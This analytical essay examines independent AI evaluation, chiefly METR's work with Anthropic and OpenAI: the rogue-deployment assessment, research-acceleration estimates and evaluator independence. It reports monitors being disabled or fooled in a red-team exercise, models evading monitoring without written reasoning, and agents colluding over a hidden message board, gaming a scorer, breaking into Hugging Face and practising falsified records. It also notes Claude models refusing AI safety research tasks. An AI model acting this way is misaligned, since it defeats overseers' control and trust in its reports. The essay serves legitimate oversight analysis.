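The *Frontier Risk Report* asked more broadly whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, using its own tests and private information about how each company used and monitored its agents.

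METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected the risk to grow within months.

Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion, because system cards usually describe one model at release, and the conclusion concerned what agents could do inside the companies, where they may have more access and different monitoring. The report also documented dozens of cases across the major companies in which agents had clearly violated developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

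But a pooled report can hide the company that most needs attention. Suppose, for illustration, that four companies monitor an average of 75% of their agents' activity. All four might be at 75%, or three might be at 95% and the fourth at 15%. A rogue deployment has to succeed at only one company, so the lowest figure may matter more than the average. Readers also can't tell whether METR's conclusion holds equally for all four companies or mainly for the weakest.

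METR let companies anonymise their information and tried not to invite comparisons between them, which made it harder to tell which company had which weaknesses. Each company could learn about its own weaknesses from its private report, but customers could not use those reports to choose between companies.

The report does name the company for one set of findings, the results of the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system. Someone at Anthropic had initiated the attack as a separate project. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that its researcher, playing a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that current models would find such an attack very hard, presumably because they do much of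 their planning in writing.

That inference is reasonable for models that need to write their plans down. But in its March review, METR mentioned preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 and other recent models sometimes evaded monitoring even when their written reasoning was turned off. The British institute's work on silent reasoning, published in December, is another reason not to rely on this protection for long.

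Anthropic may look worse than the other three companies here only because it let someone attack its monitors and let the results be published under its name. The other companies' monitors could have been better or much worse. If companies can choose when to be named, the ones that volunteer for harder tests end up looking worse.

Pooling results still has some advantages. Four competitors might not have taken part if METR had planned to rank them, and a government deciding whether the industry needs rules could use the joint conclusion without knowing which company was weakest. But it would need names to enforce those rules.

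### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI told the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had found a place to leave messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

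Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They started looking for a way to trick the program that would score their work. They soon found out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained them honestly. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not turned on the check they expected, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anybody.

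The agents' motive affects what a company should do next. METR found that the agents had divided up the work of deceiving their evaluators, that some had taken risks with their own tasks to get information for the group, and that they had practised falsifying the records of what they did. Hiding the answers better would not stop any of this, though it might have been enough if the agents had only wanted the answers.

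Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work on OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample would tend to leave out agents that had joined in the earlier cheating but not the break-in. The investigators noted the sample's gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete the data was, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

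The extra days also allowed METR to correct a basic misreading. It had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the messages, to mean a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, it learned that the word was usually the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so no person could have read them all in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Sol was also one of the models that had used the message board. METR doesn't report any sign that this distorted the results, but a model from another company would have been a useful check.

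OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or anything after 13 July, although the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private report had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

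OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. In it, OpenAI credits the investigation with informing its analysis and describes the main model as an internal prototype it never intended to release. METR had not seen the report in advance and did not verify it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything after both accounts were out.

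Within these limits, the investigation is probably the best example so far of private access improving the public record. It changed the accepted explanation of a major incident within about a month, and the investigators disclosed how much of the data they had seen.

### The transcripts nobody had searched

Anthropic found a fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, before METR had reviewed the relevant ones. An early version of Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic said its July search had missed those transcripts because the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the records.

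The wider search that followed began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude was checking the conduct of other Claude models, so the search could have missed a pattern that Claude tends to overlook.

It makes sense that preparing for an outside reader would turn up something new. A team investigating for itself can stop when it thinks it has found the problem. If it has to give its records to someone else, that person will probably ask whether they are complete, and the team has to work out how it knows. Something similar happened with the pressure on Claude's reasoning, where the word "negligible" stayed in place until METR asked for the details behind it.

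In October 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because a claim to have found nothing concerning is only as reliable as the search behind it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that all AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

Some of these discoveries might have happened anyway. Anthropic could have found the missing transcripts a few months later, or a careful employee could have asked about the training. But an outside review gives the company a deadline and a reader who doesn't share its assumptions. The benefit depends on the evaluator asking for the underlying records, since Anthropic would have had less reason to look if METR had accepted summaries.

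Outsiders learn what the company finds this way only if someone discloses it. Anthropic chose to make the fourth incident public and notified the affected parties. If Anthropic had not disclosed it, METR might have found the break-in later, but METR's agreement would have determined what it could tell anyone.

### What the British institute found

Like METR, the British AI Security Institute has run private tests whose findings became public. It found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with tasks related to AI safety research. Anthropic had seen such refusals only sometimes and said they had not significantly hindered its own work. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the refusals had been especially common in the institute's tests and said the new model refused much less.

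METR at first objected that Anthropic had not explained why its model had become less likely to refuse to help with safety research. A company could make a model more helpful with such research in general, or it could train the model until it stopped refusing the kinds of task that testers use, and only the first would mean much outside a test. Anthropic then explained the improvement privately, and METR withdrew the objection. The public therefore knows that one evaluator found a problem and that another accepted the explanation for its decline, but not what the explanation was.

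The institute's report on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions online was more dramatic. Anthropic attributed that incident and its own three earlier break-ins to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults in the models, but the institute showed how far a model with these faults could go when it met a stranger online.

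XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and the institute both concluded Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence because they disagree about the newer models. Outsiders would struggle to settle that disagreement, since they normally can't get the versions that lack cyber safeguards and repeat the tests.

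## Anthropic's research speed: private evidence and public report

If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, each new model could arrive sooner than the last, leaving evaluators less time to check it for danger. A lab can know this is happening well before outsiders do. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR investigate this with what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data". METR published its assessment on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

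### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The full report is about 100 pages long. METR used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

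Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates were among the most useful items because they let METR place a model Anthropic never released on the same timeline as its released models.

METR worked only from records and interviews, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it had to trust Anthropic's scores for them. Readers likewise have to trust METR's account of the evidence.

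Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but the division would have been useful to know. During the same weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

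### Twice as fast at what?

Most of the METR team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes these as tasks that a computer can grade automatically or with the help of a language model, unlike "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the old one.

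A single benchmark is a poor way to measure progress over several years, because models eventually get nearly everything on it right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the school-testing method that CAISI used on DeepSeek, the index uses a common scale, so an old model's results on easy tests can be compared with a new model's results on hard ones. Anthropic has its own version, AECI.

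METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main analysis found an acceleration of 1.9, meaning that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that month as before it. At that pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include, and it depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

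The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on its benchmarks, which makes strong models harder to tell apart. And a model that improves quickly at tasks with a clear answer may improve more slowly at deciding which experiment to run next.

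The unreleased models mattered to the result because they make it much harder to argue that Anthropic had made a single jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise carried on at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue this. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The figure itself was less new, since Anthropic's system cards had recently put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and then at about 1.7.

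### How much of it is due to AI

A company can speed up its research by buying more computers or hiring more people, so METR also looked at what caused the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate of progress went from 1 to 2, for example, AI would have supplied about 0.8 of the extra 1. METR presented the 80% figure as a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty.

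Anthropic's staff didn't agree on an answer either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

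*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how researchers could be 12 times faster while the models improve only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

The argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so their growth rates add. If training compute used to grow at rate *c* and the gains from methods at rate *m*, total growth was *c* + *m*. To double that while *c* stays the same, methods have to improve at a rate of 2*m* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times the old rate. This is 3 times the old rate if computing power had contributed as much as methods, and 2.5 times if it had contributed half as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

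Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. To double or triple the rate with the same computing power, a lab needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

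That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the match means little. Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the assumptions, and the polls weren't a careful measurement. The calculation is more useful for showing that the two numbers don't contradict each other.

METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. METR also found no shortage of data or computing power holding progress back.

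### What Anthropic removed

METR lists evidence that it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table lists each of METR's conclusions with the evidence that readers have for it.

| Question | METR's public answer | What readers can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | About twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks | The benchmark index, including unreleased models, and the results under other assumptions | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
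| How much is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | Staff opinions, informal polls, and the finding that training compute is not the cause | Most of METR's reasoning, and figures for each stage of training |
| Is anything about to slow it down? | METR found no clear bottleneck | Little beyond the conclusion | Details of possible bottlenecks |
| How fast will future models improve? | No published forecast | Staff reports of "signs of life" | Forecasts of future models' results |

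Readers can best judge the first question, because they can look at the index, see how much the answer changes under different assumptions, and decide whether 1.9 is convincing. They have much less evidence about the cause. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up, so someone who suspects that hiring explains it will find little in the public text to change their mind.

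Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were uncertain what to make of it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss. METR's summary would have been a decent substitute for evidence that all pointed one way, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently if they could see it.

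Anthropic's worry about helping other developers is easy to believe for some of the redacted material. A rival that knew which methods had worked, or where Anthropic expected to get stuck, could spend its own money better. It is harder to see what a rival would gain from a rough figure for AI's contribution to each stage of training. METR saw the redacted material and reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, so readers don't know whether METR considered the redactions justified.

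### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

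The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

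The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic believed because a reader could as easily have imagined 1.2. Nobody can measure research speed to two decimal places, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's view that its estimate was probably too high partly justifies the wording, but readers of the public version couldn't weigh that against the admission that the true figure might be above two.

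In its companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the public report understated the acceleration. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by that date, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

This is the clearest public benefit of METR's access to the private report. Nobody without both versions could have spotted the difference. Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting METR publish the 1.97 figure when it could have redacted it.

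METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its May review of the February risk report, objecting that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. By August Anthropic was discussing that possibility, but its public wording still made the speed-up seem further from the threshold than its private figures suggested.

### A threshold met by expectation

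The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to doing this.

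The other way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

METR's finding of "about twice as fast" does not automatically meet this test. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. If Anthropic's progress was slow for part of METR's baseline period, the policy's comparison would give a lower number. On 6 November, Cotra nevertheless concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

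Anthropic revised its position twice in about two weeks, in filings with American regulators before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had occurred in the past, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

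Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, and specifically excluded what it had observed from current models. This is consistent with the system card for Mythos 5.2, published the day before, in which Anthropic said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could have missed the news.

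It makes sense to let expectations count, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waited for a clear trend would always respond late. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. The public therefore knows that Anthropic has met the threshold but cannot see the evidence most relevant to that decision.

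Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical AI development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The company also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic checks of its models' alignment. It keeps these plans separate from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

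### Were the redactions a fair price?

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if there would otherwise be no report. On those terms, this seems right. The public learned about the unreleased models, the private August estimate and the abandoned check on safety spending, and METR could say plainly that the rest was missing. But the argument assumes that Anthropic would have refused a fuller version. Three weeks earlier, the company had promised the METR team in its offices that it would redact only in narrow categories,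 so it was evidently willing to accept less control than it used here.

The report's value also depends on how far readers trust METR, and there is some reason to trust it. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they seem to have changed their minds after seeing the evidence. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR thought that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

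Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let some people outside Anthropic check METR's reasoning without revealing it to the company's rivals. Byrne's request on behalf of a parliamentary committee had the same aim.

Brinsa is more critical and objects to both the missing evidence and the delay. METR published a week after it finished work at Anthropic, which is fast for a study of this size. But the public had to wait sixteen weeks, from 15 July (the date the August risk report covers) to 5 November, to learn how close Anthropic's private estimate had been to two. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic's models improved as much in that time as they once did in more than seven months.

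## How independent the evaluators are

In November, METR asked readers to accept conclusions based on evidence they mostly couldn't see. Whether readers should accept them depends partly on what METR stood to gain or lose. Anthropic said in October that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on operational dependence is very demanding if taken literally, because METR's team in Anthropic's offices works on the company's laptops.

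### Money and shares

An evaluator paid by a lab has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody asks it to, because the lab might not hire it again after a harsh report. METR avoids this by relying on donations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study. It also assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026).

METR has plenty of other money. In August 2026, it reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative, out of $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR's other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and people at the trading firm Jane Street. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs.

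Donors can have ties to labs too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme, and from there to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient is a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main backers have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that RAND would pass the money on to METR, but admits to having no proof.

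A more ordinary explanation is that RAND and METR were already partners on Canary. The grant could bias METR's findings if METR feared that a report damaging to Anthropic would lose it the next grant, but Gyges offers no evidence that it did. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total, which METR could probably afford to lose. Still, Gyges has found a gap in METR's rule, which bars a gift from a junior engineer at a lab but allows money that comes indirectly from the lab's investors, who may have far more at stake.

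Owning shares in a lab is a more direct problem, because the evaluator loses money if a bad finding lowers their price. People who leave a lab to become evaluators may still own some. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it hasn't removed. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a similar commitment, and calls for evaluators to follow the example of larger, established industries. The public has to trust both organisations to apply their own policies. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost little compared with $71 million and could settle part of the argument.

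### Free computing credits

METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small chunks of text by which labs measure and bill model use. Gyges points out that tokens are the labs' main product, so an evaluator that takes them in bulk receives something worth millions of dollars.

METR's usage is often heavy enough to have helped hide the theft of about $600,000 worth of credits.

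Free use of a lab's models to test them is hard to object to, because charging outsiders would only reduce the number of tests. But METR also uses free credits for its general research and engineering, which it could pay for out of donations. If it did, a lab that disliked a report could no longer raise METR's running costs by withdrawing the credits.

The credits can also affect a finding even if nobody feels pressured. METR has used labs' own models to analyse those labs' records, and a model may miss faults in closely related models.

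### Friends and job offers

METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff.

An evaluator might give a friend the benefit of the doubt over a vague answer, or drop a criticism that could strain the friendship. Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and the firm's managers could not have such ties either. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under these rules.

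The disclosure doesn't specify how close the ties are or whether the people who have them help review their friends' companies. Those details matter more than the shared building. METR could publish them for each review without naming anyone, for example by stating how many team members had a close friend or partner at the lab.

Social ties also help evaluators, because people tell their friends things they would leave out of a formal answer. But an evaluator can't easily cite a remark made at a party, and readers can't check it.

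A possible job at the lab can have a stronger effect than friendship, because it could be worth a lot of money to someone on a nonprofit salary. In the one documented case at METR, a member of the November team turned down an offer from Anthropic. METR had a colleague check that person's work, which was a reasonable response to a known conflict, but it can't do the same for a researcher who privately hopes to apply next year.

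Barring evaluators from joining a lab within, say, a year of reviewing it would help. But few people have the skills for this work, and a strict ban could drive some of them away from evaluation. Evaluation organizations also recruit from one another. Ryan Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR while at Redwood Research, and METR now lists him on its staff. Agreement between two organizations may therefore be weaker evidence if the same people have worked for both.

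### A consultancy and a government institute

Accenture has the opposite problem to METR, because Anthropic is paying it. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Together, the two companies plan to invest an average of at least $400 million a year in this work, compared with METR's $71 million.

Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing this contract more easily than a small testing firm could. Its larger conflict of interest is that it also helps clients adopt Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe would damage that business even if Anthropic took the findings well.

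The British AI Security Institute is publicly funded and appears to take no fees or donations from the labs it tests. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison with its American counterpart. It has shown some independence by contradicting Anthropic about why the newer Claude models behaved better. But it needs the labs' consent to test their unreleased models, and it answers to ministers, who may want those companies to invest in Britain.

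| | METR | Accenture | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors | Anthropic | Taxpayers |
| What else it gets from the labs | Free tokens | Business from clients who adopt Claude | Access to unreleased models |
| Who can end its access | The lab | Anthropic | The lab |
| Likeliest reason to soften a finding | To keep the lab's cooperation | To protect its sales | To please ministers or keep the lab's cooperation |

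The British institute also helps fund METR. This gives METR a source of income other than AI donors, but makes the two organisations less useful as checks on each other.

If Collin Burns lost the job of running CAISI, the American institute, because of earlier work at Anthropic, then a tie to a lab may be a political liability there. A later director could be tempted to treat a lab more harshly than the evidence warrants if the government dislikes it.

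### The price of good relations

All of these evaluators depend on the labs for access they can't get elsewhere. METR can replace a donor or buy its own tokens, but only the lab can provide an unreleased model or its own incident records.

For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task and a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, which appeared in the company's system card. METR stated under the heading "Note on independence" that it was not paid for the work and that Anthropic could edit the summary. But a lab that supplies most of the evidence can influence a finding through what it supplies,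 even if it doesn't pay the evaluator.

In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR admitted that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had affected its work. That need was one reason it let companies leave the exercise silently. METR also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, so it presumably accepted some that it would otherwise have challenged. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

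A careful author would leave out such a claim anyway. But it would be a problem if METR was less strict with claims that flattered the companies. If a draft contained five flattering claims and five unflattering ones, all doubtful, dropping all ten would be fair, but dropping only the unflattering five would make the companies look better, even if every remaining sentence were true. METR's admission doesn't show which of these is closer to what it did.

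METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to believe it. Still, the absence of a criticism in that report is weak evidence that there was nothing to criticise. The criticisms METR did publish deserve more weight, because it had a reason to leave them out.

A reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is mostly right, since a lab can release a model without METR, but METR needs the lab's cooperation to study its private records. Still, Anthropic would look bad if it expelled METR after a critical report, because it has publicly promised outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

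METR's bargaining power will shrink as Anthropic finds other evaluators, because Anthropic could then keep its promise without METR. The company already works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Having more evaluators should, however, give more chances to catch a mistake.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges's essay appeared on 16 September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Amodei had named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent.

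Gyges replied that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic and understaffed, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. A bank supervisor works for the government, and bankers who break the law can go to prison. If METR's staff make themselves unwelcome, Anthropic can send them home. Gyges thought the comparison to bank supervision was so misleading that it looked like an attempt to sabotage real oversight, and called METR complicit for not correcting it.

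METR had tried to correct a similar impression before, when it asked people not to describe its early pilots as audits. Nine days after Gyges's essay, Cotra (2026) worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, and labs don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It supports Gyges's view that METR is not like a bank supervisor, but on the different ground that even a fully independent evaluator would lack settled methods.

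Anthropic wrote on 18 September that embedded evaluators help make its accountability verifiable without reducing it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. This claim is more modest than the comparison with banks suggests. In October, Anthropic also gave up its veto over what the METR team in its offices publishes. Gyges wrote before those terms existed, but they still give METR no power over the company's decisions.

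METR's record is better evidence that it is not too close to the companies than either company's statements about independence. In October its reviewers found Anthropic's case on misalignment inadequate, and in November METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold months before the company said so. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack and on similar risks across the industry. Anthropic brought METR into its offices after critical reviews in March and May, so METR evidently did not lose its access over those criticisms.

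However, in every review of Anthropic's risk reports so far, METR has agreed that the risk was low. It may well have been right each time, but nobody knows whether METR's friendships and working relationships would survive if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release, or how Anthropic would react. METR has criticised Anthropic in public, though not yet under that kind of pressure. The close ties are real, but Gyges's claim that METR is not meaningfully independent goes further than the evidence.

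The complaint about staffing is better supported. Gyges cites METR telling the press that it had about 35 employees, and METR's website now names 27 technical staff. EconoTimes put the team inside Anthropic at six people, in a company with thousands of employees. METR reported in June that it had been hiring researchers, a chief operating officer and policy staff, and the $71 million should pay for more hires. But *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said that a larger role would depend on finding the right people without taking effort away from METR's scientific work, which it put first.

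Six people can still find important mistakes. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by asking to see the questions, which took curiosity more than a large staff. But a team this small can't watch everything that happens at Anthropic, or assure the public that it has missed nothing serious.

Gyges's point about revocable access still holds. The October terms limit what Anthropic can remove from a report, but they don't oblige it to keep giving METR access. Only a law or a binding contract could do that. METR therefore cannot stop Anthropic, but it can tell the public things the company would not have volunteered, for as long as the company gives it access.

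### What lab staff may tell an evaluator

An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a lab can still reach the wrong conclusion if the lab's employees are afraid to talk to it. This became a public issue in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three people who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that the first version of the story named neither the researchers nor the organisation. OpenAI said its investigation found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

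The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak also wrote on X that the stated reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI gave Korbak no further details. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that "talking to METR" was part of the job.

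According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejected this on 9 October. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called what had happened a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared or with whom.

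Parts of both accounts could be true. Someone whose job includes talking to METR can still give it a document that the job doesn't cover, and a company can use a vague confidentiality rule to get rid of inconveniently frank employees. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what the three shared. It is also unclear whether METR was the organisation in the *Journal*'s story, since Korbak's account concerns METR but Balesni's work involved other companies.

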